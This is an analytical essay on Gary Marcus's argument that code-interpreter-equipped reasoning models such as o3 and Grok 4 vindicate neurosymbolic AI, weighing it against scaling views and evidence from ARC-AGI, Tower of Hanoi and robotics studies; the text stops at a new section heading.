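# Gary Marcus's claim that tool-using reasoning models vindicate neurosymbolic AI

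## What Marcus argued in 2025

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with symbol manipulation. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights learned from data rather than on rules written by hand. Symbol manipulation means computing with explicit variables, structures and rules, as algebra, logic and ordinary software do. The two approaches developed as rival traditions. Frank Rosenblatt built early neural networks in the 1950s, and Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio later led the revival that produced deep learning, which uses networks with many layers. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Herbert Simon helped found the symbolic tradition. The survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) defines the combined field as bringing the two traditions together "for added value", without specifying how closely they must be integrated.

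Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for neurosymbolic AI for some thirty years. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (July 2025), he wrote that the leading companies had adopted it without admitting it. OpenAI's o3 and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, are large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text. Both are also reasoning models, which means their developers trained them to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Both can also use tools, the ability that matters most to Marcus's argument.

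### How a tool call works

Suppose a user asks a model to multiply 4,817 by 6,239. A model with a code interpreter, a tool that runs programs, can handle the request like this:

1. The model reads the question and, before giving any answer, writes a one-line Python program, `print(4817 * 6239)`, with a marker that labels the line as code to run.
2. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, detects the marker, pauses the model and passes the line to the interpreter.
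3. The interpreter carries out the multiplication by fixed rules and prints 30053263.
4. The harness adds that output to the text the model is reading, and the model continues from there. It may now answer, or write a corrected program if the output was an error message.

The model's weights stay the same; only its input text has grown. The interpreter multiplies any two whole numbers correctly, including pairs no one has multiplied before, but it also runs whatever it receives. If the model writes a plus sign where it needed a multiplication sign, the interpreter adds the numbers correctly and returns the wrong answer. In *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) make the same point about tools in general. They write that reliability depends on which tool the model selects and how it combines the results, and they call both "often brittle".

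### Three ideas from 2001

Marcus's case starts from human psychology. His book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) treats symbol manipulation as three separable hypotheses about the mind. In the 2025 essay, he recasts them as three requirements for AI.

The first is operations over variables. In the equation y = 3x + 2, x stands for any number, so the rule works even for a number nobody has tried. Marcus's reason for thinking that neural networks lack this ability goes back to an experiment he ran in the 1990s and describes again in *Deep Learning* (Marcus 2018). He trained small networks on the function f(x) = x, with numbers written in binary, and showed them only even numbers. The networks learned their examples and handled some even numbers they had not seen, but they failed on every odd number, giving 14 for 15, for example. Even numbers in binary end in 0, so the last output had always been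 0 in training, and the networks kept producing 0. A person sees at once that the last digit should be treated like the others. Adding hidden units and layers did not help. These networks were tiny by present standards, and the result proves nothing directly about modern language models, but it shows the kind of failure Marcus has been looking for ever since, in which a network performs well near its training examples and poorly outside them.

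Structured representations are the second requirement. "Horse rides astronaut" and "astronaut rides horse" contain the same words, so a system has to work out the difference in meaning from how the words are combined.

The third element is records that separate individuals from kinds, as a database does with a separate entry for each customer. Without them, a system is liable to assume that whatever tends to be true of similar people is true of a particular person. Marcus says he warned of this form of overgeneralization in 2001, and he regards the hallucinations of language models (confident false statements) as the same problem.

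### From 2018 to 2022

Marcus proposed combining deep learning with symbolic systems, though his critics have often taken him for an opponent of deep learning as such. The 2018 paper lists ten weaknesses of deep learning, but Marcus also writes there that the field need not abandon it and should treat it as "one tool among many". He considered deep learning stronger at perception and symbolic systems stronger at inference, though he admitted that symbolic systems were often brittle by themselves.

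Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, developed the proposal into a four-part programme: a hybrid architecture, large stores of abstract and causal knowledge, reasoning, and internal models of the world that the system updates as events unfold. Hybrids, he wrote, may be necessary for robust intelligence but are "surely not sufficient". In a passage important to the later dispute, he imagines the discovery of a working neural network whose components map exactly onto variables, bindings and operations. He would count that as a victory for both neural networks and symbol manipulation, whatever the designers had intended. If nothing in the network mapped onto symbols, he would count it as a defeat for symbol manipulation.

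Two essays followed in 2022. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, in the magazine *Nautilus*, Marcus attacked the idea that more data and larger networks would be enough. He argued that the so-called scaling laws were observations that might stop holding, and that they measured how well a model predicts words rather than how well it comprehends. He also pointed to a 2021 contest in NetHack, which generates new dungeons for every game. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entry by three to one.

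The other essay, *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, was a reply to LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning, who had suggested that networks might learn to manipulate symbols. Marcus answered that "of course" they might. He wrote that how a system acquires an ability is a separate question from how it works once it has the ability, and that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid." But he thought a system had to start with either symbol manipulation itself or some mechanism capable of acquiring it, and he judged that the deep learning systems of the day had neither.

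### The argument of July 2025

Marcus wrote the 2025 essay a few days after the launch of Grok 4. It mixes technical claims with much history and some score-settling. Its argument can be laid out as four premises and a conclusion.

1. Enlarging pretraining, the first and most general stage of a language model's training, has met diminishing returns.
2. Language models do better on many tasks when they can write and run code.
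3. Code is symbolic, so a language model with a code interpreter is a neurosymbolic system.
4. Google DeepMind's most successful systems, among them AlphaGo, AlphaFold, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, are hybrids of neural and symbolic parts.
5. Therefore events have vindicated neurosymbolic AI.

Marcus supports the first premise with two remarks from November 2024. The investor Marc Andreessen spoke of several models hitting the same ceiling, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke of a debate over whether scaling had hit a wall. Marcus also cites a chart from the Grok 4 launch that plots results on a very hard set of exam questions against computing power. The results without tools seemed to him to be levelling off well short of the top. He acknowledges that the units on the horizontal axis were unclear, which makes it hard to tell how fast the returns were diminishing, or whether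 they were diminishing at all. Two remarks and one chart are weak evidence, but the premise is modest, since it covers only pretraining and not other uses of computing power.

The second premise has better support, partly from the same chart, where results with tools were far above those without. Marcus also asked ChatGPT for a small crossword grid, and as far as he could tell it did not use its interpreter. It listed 4 down as REACT, but the letters in that column spelled RCRCT. With code, o3 built a correct grid faster than he could have done by hand. This is an anecdote, but a useful one, because each word across was fine and the error was in tracking how the rows and columns constrain one another.

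Premise 3 depends on how "neurosymbolic" is defined. Marcus borrows his definition from the machine learning researcher François Chollet, and people who work in the field mostly accept it. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez (2025) argues that a system is neurosymbolic when it actually manipulates symbols, for instance by executing a program that the network has generated. Being programmed in Python, or taking in and putting out symbols, is not enough. Chiatti and colleagues likewise list a model that calls a Python interpreter among neurosymbolic systems. *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, by Mättas, Järv and Tammet, sets a stricter test, requiring that symbolic structures with well-defined semantics "participate directly in learning or inference". The premise is therefore safe under the broad definition but less so under the strict one.

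Marcus also argues that reasoning models borrow from the symbolic tradition when they search, or when they produce several solutions and aggregate the results, whereas older networks made a single pass from input to output. He believes that most modern models learn partly from data generated by systems of symbolic rules. He acknowledges that his evidence for this is weaker, since the companies publish little, and he names only the Chinese developer DeepSeek as having acknowledged the practice. Moreover, a network trained on rule-generated examples may afterwards run with no symbolic component. If rules anywhere in a model's history make it a hybrid, almost every current system qualifies, and vindicating hybrids gives less guidance on how to build the next one.

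Marcus also argues that Hinton's hostility to symbols and hybrid systems deprived other approaches of money and talent, and that it "probably delayed discovery of useful tools like Code Interpreter by years". In 2015 Hinton compared symbols to the luminiferous aether, the medium that physicists once wrongly believed light needed, and he later compared hybrid systems to putting electricity into a petrol engine instead of building an electric car. These remarks establish the hostility, but Marcus offers only his own judgement that it caused a delay, and he names no project that would have produced such a tool sooner.

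### Useful, necessary, built in

The word "vindicated" covers at least three different claims, and the evidence for one of them may do nothing for the next.

- **Useful:** adding symbolic components to neural networks improves results.
- **Necessary:** without symbolic machinery, neural networks cannot reach reliable general intelligence.
- **Built in:** engineers have to supply the symbolic machinery, because a network will not learn it from data.

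The essay's evidence addresses the usefulness claim, which Marcus words carefully. He says that systems with code interpreters "often outperform" those without, at least on a range of tasks. He also asserts necessity when he calls the three ideas of 2001 indispensable and says that neither tradition can really stand on its own. But a gain from tools cannot establish necessity. People do sums faster with a calculator, which doesn't show that they could never have learned to do them without one. Premise 1, the weakest of the four, is meant to supply the missing support by showing that the purely neural approach has reached its limit.

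Only one sentence in the essay bears directly on the third claim. Marcus writes of OpenAI and its interpreter that "they are innately building in that capacity, rather than learning it." This is true of the interpreter, which human programmers wrote, but much less clearly true of the skill of using one, which includes recognising that a problem calls for code, writing the right program and reading the output. Marcus's wider position does not require the claim, since he had granted in 2022 that a hybrid might be learned.

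His caveats are more substantial than the essay's triumphant title suggests. He writes that none of this means artificial general intelligence (AGI) is close, and that a neurosymbolic foundation is "likely to be necessary but not sufficient" for it. Adding an interpreter to a language model may be the wrong kind of hybrid; he wants closer integration and suspects that keeping the language model at the core is a mistake. He notes that o3 hallucinated more than its predecessor o1, despite its interpreter. The code also still comes from a network that depends on similarity to its training examples, so on unfamiliar problems it "can be buggy, or altogether flawed".

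That last admission complicates the argument more than Marcus acknowledges. If the interpreter's results are only as good as the program it receives, part of any success with tools is due to the network that wrote the program, and a better network would make the same interpreter more useful.

### The 2026 restatement

Marcus returned to the argument in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026), a paper for AAAI, a major academic AI conference, written with Vaishak Belle, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh. The paper is less polemical and describes the field as a "broad church" that includes training networks under logical constraints and translating ordinary language into formulas for a separate program to solve. It also includes code interpreters. In a footnote, Belle and Marcus ask whether a Python interpreter counts in quite the same way as a SAT solver,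 a program that determines whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. They say they "gloss over the point", although the July 2025 argument depends on it.

Belle and Marcus make a weaker and a stronger claim about whether neurosymbolic AI is necessary. In one place they call it "likely necessary", arguing that reliable answers about the world require explicit models of it, though they again say it is not sufficient. Elsewhere they argue that logical reasoning must still work when names or symbols change, and that language models may do well on problems they met in training but struggle with slight variations. From this they infer that a solver "distinct from the LLM machinery is unavoidable". Engineers install a separate solver, so this is much closer to the built-in claim than anything Marcus wrote in 2022. It is also a large step from failures of particular models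 to a limit on all of them.

They are also cautious about tools. They write that interpreters and similar plug-ins help with straightforward mathematics, but that results are uneven on word problems that mix science and mathematics, because models often lack the common sense to turn the words into a calculation and do not reliably understand how to use the tools. Their source is an article that Marcus wrote with the computer scientist Ernest Davis in 2023, before o3 or any other reasoning model had appeared.

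## Why defenders of scaling say tool use fits their view

People who defend scaling hold at least two views. On the narrow view, more data and computing power in pretraining are enough by themselves. On the broad view, progress comes from applying more computing power to general methods, including pretraining, reinforcement learning and search. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training adjusts its weights to make rewarded actions more likely. In search, a system generates many possible answers and keeps the best. Learning to run code through reinforcement learning goes beyond the narrow view, but it is the kind of progress that the broad view predicts.

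Marcus criticizes the narrow view. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he writes that the "pure scaling of pretraining data" has failed, and that his 2022 criticism concerned scaling "as it was then defined". Some prominent researchers now doubt that view too. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who long championed larger networks, expected another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform what AI can do. A defender of the broad view can accept all of this and still deny that it vindicates neurosymbolic AI.

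### The broad view

Defenders of neural networks often quote *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton thinks AI researchers keep repeating the same pattern. They build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which improves it at first, but then progress levels off and a rival that relies on more computation overtakes it. In speech recognition, for example, statistical models beat programs that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton says two methods, search and learning, seem to scale without limit, and he recommends building in only general methods of discovery rather than what people have already discovered.

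Sutton's chess example makes it harder to cite him against symbolic methods. The program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 was ordinary symbolic software, with explicit positions and rules. It won by massive search, and Sutton notes that learning played little part. He is therefore contrasting general methods with human knowledge of a particular domain, not neural networks with symbols. A Python interpreter contains no knowledge of chess or speech, so someone who accepts the bitter lesson can also accept the interpreter.

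Sutton himself sounds less accommodating. In November 2025 he told *Nature* that the bitter lesson still applied and that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake." Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, a reprint of the *Nature* article, presents this as a comment on neurosymbolic AI in general. "Manually crafted" fits a hand-built store of facts better than a model's own decision to run a program. The article also reports that many researchers think Sutton overstates his case and cite Stockfish, the best chess program, which combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves.

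Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a more detailed version of the broad view in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei said he had held the same hypothesis since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". According to the hypothesis, clever new techniques matter little compared with a few basic ingredients: computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two conditions that keep the calculations numerically stable. Such objectives include predicting text and reaching a goal for a reward, so by his account the hypothesis covered reinforcement learning from the beginning.

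Amodei also disputes Marcus's premise about diminishing returns. He said that pretraining was still producing gains and that reinforcement learning now showed the same pattern. On mathematics contests, for instance, each tenfold increase in training time adds roughly the same number of points. Amodei sells these models, so he has an interest in the claim. Patel pointed out that no scaling law for reinforcement learning was publicly known. Sutskever also had doubts, noting that models learn relatively little from reinforcement learning for the computing power it uses.

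Amodei's version of the scaling view includes pretraining, reinforcement learning, search and tools, but it can still be refuted because it denies that progress needs new, specially designed components. It would be wrong if reliable reasoning turned out to require the explicit models of the world that Marcus wants engineers to build.

### What the label rules out

Chollet, whose definition Marcus uses, wrote that combining a language model with a code interpreter "obviously" qualifies as neurosymbolic, since the interpreter is an enormously complex symbolic system. He put AlphaGo in the same category and called these definitions "universally accepted". Acceptance is not quite universal, since Mättas and colleagues set a stricter test and some other definitions are looser. Henry Kautz, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, drew up a widely used classification whose first type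 is standard deep learning with symbols, such as text, as input and output. d'Avila Garcez noted in 2020 that some would call this a stretch. Including that type would make even GPT-2 neurosymbolic, though Marcus describes GPT-2 as a pure language model.

A looser definition of neurosymbolic AI makes it easier to show that the approach works, but we learn less from showing it. Readers of the forum LessWrong argued about this a year before Marcus's essay. Ryan Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, had used a language model to write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle in ARC-AGI, Chollet's benchmark of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Greenblatt expected ARC-AGI to be one more benchmark that "just gets solved by scale", given suitable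 tools and prompting.

One commenter relayed the opposing view, that a language model with an interpreter is neurosymbolic and not merely scale. Another replied that if any use of a Python interpreter counts, the claim that neurosymbolic methods are necessary is uninteresting, and that one might as well argue that evolution failed to produce intelligent software engineers because people are much worse at the job without an interpreter. A third proposed giving a language model the puzzles as prompts and having it return the solutions directly, since a high score would show that neurosymbolic methods were unnecessary.

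The proposal answers the complaint that the claim is empty, because it describes a result that would contradict the claim. Six months later, when o3 took the test, Chollet reported "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reposted. A high score meets the proposed condition only if the model ran no programs to reach its answers.

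Even if a model solved the puzzles without running a program, that would refute only the claim that it needs a separate symbolic program. Marcus could reply that the network had learned to manipulate symbols internally, which by his 2020 criterion would be a success for both traditions. Researchers would have to examine the network's internal workings to check this, because a benchmark score doesn't show them. Another commenter suggested that a developer could train a model on the programs themselves until it solved the puzzles without running any. If that worked, an external and plainly symbolic component would have become a pattern in the model's weights.

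### The interpreter and the skill of using it

Marcus treats the code interpreter as a capacity that OpenAI built in. The two companies whose models appear in his title say they trained those models to use tools. OpenAI (2025) announced that it had used reinforcement learning to teach o3 and the smaller o4-mini both to use tools and to reason about when to use them. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) reports that Grok 4 also learned to use tools through reinforcement learning, including a code interpreter and a web browser.

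Reinforcement learning can teach a model to use tools without an explicit rule. Suppose a model attempts many long multiplications and earns the reward more often when it calls the interpreter. Training then makes such calls more likely on similar problems, even though nobody has told the model to use code for them. In their announcements, OpenAI and xAI both present this training as scaling. OpenAI used ten times more computing power for reinforcement learning than before and observed the same "more compute = better performance" trend as in pretraining. xAI ran its reinforcement learning on a cluster of 200,000 graphics processors, at what it calls pretraining scale.

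Neither company published its full training recipe, so the announcements do not show how much of the models' skill with tools came from reinforcement learning and how much came from earlier training on code. But they are enough to correct Marcus's description, which treats parts with different origins as one.

| Part of the system | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The interpreter | Programmers wrote it |
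| The harness and the format of tool calls | Engineers designed them |
| The practice tasks and rewards | Engineers chose them |
| Recognising when code would help, writing it and using the output | The model learned it in training |

Training by reward also gets around an old objection to hybrids. LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Networks usually learn by calculating how a slight change in each weight would alter the output, then adjusting the weights a little at a time. That calculation cannot pass through a program whose output jumps from one discrete value to another. Reinforcement learning does not need it to, because the interpreter's output becomes more text for the model to read, and training adjusts only how likely the model is to write that program. Marcus can fairly point out that a combination LeCun considered unworkable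 now works, while defenders of scaling can credit a general learning method for that success.

Three rows of the table still describe human design, and the most contentious is the choice of practice tasks. In the Amodei interview, Patel said that Sutton is himself sceptical of language models and tentatively paraphrased his reason, which is that a system with the core of human learning would not need purpose-built training environments to learn to use a spreadsheet or a web browser. If so, the laboratories are still putting human knowledge in by hand, one environment at a time. Amodei, speaking only for Anthropic, answered that it wants the model to generalise and is not trying to teach it every possible skill. He compared the present stage with GPT-1, which learned from a narrow range of mostly literary text and generalised poorly, whereas GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and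 did much better. His answer implies that models trained on enough different tools should be able to use unfamiliar ones without further training.

Whether or not any of this is right, Marcus can reply, as he did in 2022, that a hybrid remains a hybrid if it learned to be one. In the same essay he distinguished three kinds of system. Some come with the full apparatus of symbol manipulation, some lack it but can acquire it, and some can't acquire it even with suitable training. He thought the deep learning systems of the day were of the third kind. A model with an interpreter doesn't fit neatly into any of the three, because the apparatus is ready-made but outside the network, and the network has to learn to use it. With this reply, Marcus can still claim that tool-using models are hybrids, but not that engineers must supply everything that makes them work.

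### Inside or outside

People use calculators without having one in the brain, so the success of an external tool may be weak evidence of what a mind or a neural network must contain. Greenblatt made a similar comparison when a reader objected that the ARC result belonged to the human who designed the procedure, with GPT-4o doing only part of the work. Greenblatt replied that by that standard humans cannot do mechanical engineering either, and only humans together with schools and design software can. He thought this was a very unusual way to use the words.

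The comparison has a philosophical background in the 2022 exchange between Marcus and his critics, which included Browning and LeCun's *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*. Browning and LeCun set out two accounts of where symbols come from. On the nativist account, which they attribute to Marcus, people are born able to manipulate symbols, and written words and numerals derive from this ability. On the empiricist account, people invented symbols to coordinate with one another, and the calculations we do in our heads derive from public practices such as arithmetic and language. They describe deep learning as a search for "the right kind of symbol-using behaviors" in the world, with no need for symbols inside the machine. They were writing before o3 existed, but their account fits a model with an interpreter well, because the network uses symbols much as a person uses pencil and paper.

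Marcus objected that they had misdescribed him. He had never claimed that a system that starts without symbol manipulation cannot acquire it, and *The Algebraic Mind* had left open whether the capacity was innate. He also thought they had ignored his best evidence. In his laboratory's experiments, infants picked up abstract patterns and extended them beyond the examples they had heard, long before anyone could have taught them arithmetic or map-reading. If he is right about what the infants were doing, some symbol manipulation comes before the public practices that are supposed to explain it. But this evidence is about humans, and it does not show whether an artificial network needs the same starting point. The success of code interpreters is not evidence either way on that question.

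Browning and LeCun were not defending scaling either. They wrote that nobody could build human-like intelligence "just by scaling up" and that reinforcement learning was not enough. Marcus welcomed the agreement. Whether machines can learn to use symbols is a separate question from whether more computing power will get them to do so, and LeCun answers the two differently.

Marcus's stronger reply is that the whole system should be judged. He complains in the 2025 essay that companies "still pretend it's all 'a model'" when the product also depends on tools and other code. A customer who wants a correct crossword grid does not care which component produced it. This is hard to fault as an engineering claim, but it creates a problem for his older theory. His three requirements from 2001 began as hypotheses about what goes on inside a mind. An interpreter called as a tool performs operations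 over variables, but the network that calls it may still perform none itself.

### Search and sampling

Marcus considers search and the combining of several attempts to be borrowed from symbolic AI, and he says the same of the extra computing power that reasoning models use while answering. xAI describes the same kind of technique in terms of scaling. It calls the method that lets Grok 4 Heavy consider several hypotheses at once "parallel test-time compute".

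Greenblatt's experiment shows why both descriptions seem natural. For each puzzle, GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 candidate programs. An interpreter ran them on the example grids, of which there were usually three, and ordinary code selected a program that got every example right. The interpreter then ran that program on the new grid to produce the answer. Everything after the first step is symbolic by Chollet's definition. Yet accuracy depended on quantity in a regular way. Over the range he tested, each doubling of the number of programs, *k*, added about three percentage points:

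accuracy ≈ *a* + 3 log₂ *k*

Here *a* is a constant that depends on the model and the prompt. Ten times as many programs would add about ten points, though Greenblatt notes that the line cannot continue forever, since it would pass 100%.

The network was just as important. Greenblatt observes that picking the best of several thousand random Python programs would achieve nothing, so the model's guesses must already have been close to the right answer. But without the exact check against the examples, he would have had no comparable way to find the few good programs among thousands of bad ones. The result depended on the network, the checking and the computing power, and the experiment gives no principled way to divide the credit among them.

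Both sides can claim search as part of their tradition. Symbolic programs relied on it for decades, and Sutton named it as one of his two methods that scale. Their main disagreement is about what to add next. A defender of the broad view would keep the checking procedure simple and use more compute for training and sampling. Marcus would add structure: explicit knowledge, models of the world, and closer integration than a tool call provides.

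Kautz comes from the neurosymbolic side, but his position is surprisingly close to that of the laboratories. In *Tools Are All You Need*, the paper for a 2024 talk entitled "Neuro-symbolic AI, or Are We Already There?", he argues that giving a language model formal reasoning tools, such as theorem provers and planners, is sufficient for a "base-level integration" of fast, intuitive thinking with slow, deliberate reasoning. He concedes that language models reason erratically, sometimes solving hard problems and then failing simple ones, but he considers them good at recognising when to hand a task to a tool, translating the request and interpreting the result. A draft of the essay appears in the workshop proceedings *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (Nerode and Liu 2024), and the University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning* page lists it as a 2025 paper in *AI Magazine*.

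He illustrates this with a puzzle. Three houses, A, B and C, stand in a row. Alice, Bob and Charles own one each. Each house has one pet, and the pets are a bird, a cat and a dog. The cat lives in Alice's house, the dog does not live next door to the cat, and Charles's house is to the right of Alice's. GPT-4 reasoned step by step and got it wrong. Kautz's remedy was to give the model a SAT solver. One way to use a solver is to turn every possibility, such as "Alice owns house A", into a variable that is either true or false. This takes eighteen variables, nine for owners and nine for pets, and the solver looks for a combination of values that satisfies all the clues.

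The puzzle also shows what the language model still has to do. The clues put Alice and the cat in A, the bird in B and the dog in C. If "to the right of" means immediately to the right, Charles must live in B and Bob in C. If it means anywhere to the right, Bob could also live in B and Charles in C. The solver can handle either version correctly, but the language model has to choose one when it translates the clue into logic.

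Kautz's classification already included this arrangement. *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations of Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes his Neuro[Symbolic] type as a neural network that calls on an embedded symbolic component when it needs one, and reports that Kautz thought this type had the most potential. d'Avila Garcez's stricter account of the type requires true symbolic reasoning inside a neural engine, which an external solver does not obviously provide. Kautz and Marcus agree that a language model with a solver is neurosymbolic but disagree about its potential. Kautz regards the combination as a simple form of intelligence that researchers could already study, whereas Marcus doubts that the language model should be at the centre.

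## What code tools add to language models

Marcus's second premise, that language models often do better when they can run code, has the most supporting evidence. But the scores he had in July 2025 don't separate the effect of code from the effects of several other things.

### The scores from 2025

The chart that Marcus cited includes results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard questions written by nearly 1,000 experts on subjects from the classics to quantum chemistry. According to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, Grok 4 scored 25.4% alone and 38.6% with tools. Grok 4 Heavy, a version that runs several agents on a problem, scored 44.4%. All three figures came from xAI's own testing.

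Tools raised Grok 4's score by about half, but they included both web search and code execution, and the scores don't show how much each contributed. A search can supply a fact that the model never learned, which is little evidence for symbol manipulation. It can also turn up the answer itself. OpenAI found that models with a browser sometimes got answers this way, so it blocked certain websites, used another model to look for suspicious attempts, and marked those attempts wrong.

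The choice of network also mattered. With tools, Google's Gemini Pro scored 26.9% and OpenAI's o3 scored 24.9%, so Grok 4 without tools did about as well as its closest rivals with them. The increase from 38.6% to 44.4% came from running more agents, which uses more computing power.

Marcus also took the chart as a sign that pretraining was reaching its limits. But the chart plots accuracy over the course of training, and xAI had just increased the computing power it used for reinforcement learning more than tenfold. If the curve without tools was flattening, the cause may have been reinforcement learning, pretraining or the exam itself. Because the chart doesn't isolate the returns to pretraining, it can't establish Marcus's first premise.

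OpenAI reports that o4-mini scored 99.5% and o3 scored 98.4% on AIME 2025, an American mathematics contest for strong secondary-school students, when given a Python interpreter but no web search. It says that Python improved both models' results, but warns against comparing these scores with those of models without tools, because a computer makes the exam considerably easier. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a short program can sometimes find one by trying all the cases. The scores show that the models use Python well, but they don't measure how well the models do without it.

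ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to the grid puzzles Greenblatt used, requires no outside facts. Grok 4 scored 15.9% on it in July 2025, nearly double the score of Claude Opus 4. The foundation that runs the benchmark confirmed Grok 4's results on puzzles xAI had not seen. But xAI's announcement does not include separate scores with and without code, so the result does not show whether a model can solve the puzzles without running programs.

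### The Tower of Hanoi

Exact puzzles make a cleaner test, because the question contains all the rules and a simulator can check every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, *n* discs of different sizes start stacked by size on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one.

To move *n* discs, you move the *n* − 1 smaller discs out of the way, then move the largest, then put the smaller ones back on top of it. If T(*n*) is the minimum number of moves, then:

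T(*n*) = 2T(*n* − 1) + 1, which gives T(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1

Three discs need 7 moves, 8 discs need 255 and 10 discs need 1,023. The solution roughly doubles in length with each disc, but the program that produces it stays the same:

```python
def hanoi(n, start, goal, spare):
    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, start, spare, goal)
        print(start, "to", goal)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, goal, start)
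```

This is an operation over a variable in Marcus's sense. A model that can write and run these five lines gets every move right.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on this puzzle and three others, and had them write out the moves themselves. The models dated from early 2025 and included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Claude was almost perfect with five discs, which take 31 moves, but its accuracy was close to zero with eight or more. When the prompt included the algorithm, the models still failed at about the same point. They therefore seem to have had more trouble carrying out the procedure than finding it, and a code interpreter can carry it out for them.

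A low rate of random errors would explain part of the failure. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would complete 255 moves without a mistake about 77% of the time, 1,023 moves about 36% of the time, and the 4,095 moves needed for twelve discs less than 2% of the time. So a model could understand the puzzle and still fail on long versions.

Slips do not explain everything that Shojaee and colleagues found. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the models failed, the models wrote shorter chains of reasoning, although they had plenty of room for longer ones. Claude also failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples of larger versions of that puzzle, because these are rare on the web. Their explanation fits the complaint Marcus has made since his experiments in the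 1990s.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that the experiment did not separate reasoning ability from limits on output, that some puzzles may have had no solution, and that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty. Its human author, who signs as Alex, credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, dismisses the critique as AI-generated, "error-ridden" and written as a joke.

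The objections need an answer regardless of who wrote them, and simple arithmetic can test the one about output. Shojaee and colleagues allowed up to 64,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. That is about 250 tokens per move with eight discs and about 60 with ten, which should be enough. With fifteen discs it is fewer than two, so no model could write out the answer. The objection therefore holds for very tall towers but does not explain the failures at eight discs.

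The comment also recommends accepting solutions in other forms, to separate understanding an algorithm from executing it. If a program counts as an answer, the puzzle becomes a standard programming exercise, and the number of discs hardly matters.

### A robot stacking blocks

Marcus regards *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026), a robotics study from Tufts University, as a conceptual replication of the Apple result. The study compared two kinds of system on the Tower of Hanoi, played with blocks and a simulated robot arm. One was a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written command into arm movements. The other was a neurosymbolic hybrid, in which a conventional planning program chose the moves and small neural networks located the blocks and controlled the arm.

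With three blocks, the hybrid succeeded in 95% of attempts, while the better of two versions of the neural model succeeded in 34%. With four blocks, which neither system had been trained on, the hybrid succeeded in 78% of attempts and both neural versions failed every time. Training the hybrid also took about one-eightieth of the energy.

A control run by Duggan and colleagues complicates the apparent evidence for symbolic planning in these results. They gave the second neural version a perfect plan, one step at a time, and it did not complete a single game, even with three blocks. They attribute most of the neural models' failures to poor execution, such as repeatedly missing a grasp, rather than to choosing the wrong sequence of moves.

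Their figures for single moves support the same conclusion. A three-block game takes seven moves, so if each move succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole game should succeed with probability *p*⁷.

| System | One move | Predicted, three blocks (*p*⁷) | Observed, three blocks | Observed, four blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural model, one overall command | 87% | 38% | 34% | 0% |
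| Neural model with a perfect plan | 59.6% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Neurosymbolic hybrid | 99% | 93% | 95% | 78% |

The prediction is rough because moves in a real game are not independent, but it is close to all three observed results. Most of the hybrid's lead with three blocks could therefore come from better control of the arm, which the neural part of the system handles.

The four-block game gives Marcus better support. The same calculation for its fifteen moves predicts that the neural model with one overall command would succeed about 12% of the time, but it never did. Both neural versions tended to repeat the opening of the three-block game, which puts the first block on the wrong platform in the four-block game. The planner avoided this mistake because it worked out a new sequence from the rules. The hybrid inferred those rules from 50 demonstrations of simple stacking, with some labels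 from people, though its planning program was ready-made.

Duggan and colleagues also asked general models to plan the game from pictures of the start and the goal, with the rules in the prompt. GPT-5 produced an optimal plan in 84% of 50 attempts and an invalid one in the rest, while two much smaller models never produced a valid plan. A conventional planner is more reliable and much cheaper to run. But the difference between GPT-5 and the small models shows how much planning ability can vary between networks when the symbolic parts stay the same.

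Marcus concedes that the Tufts hybrid was "purpose-built" and says he would prefer a general system that could work out what each situation requires. A language model that writes its own programs is closer to such a system than the Tufts robot is.

### Letting a model use a solver

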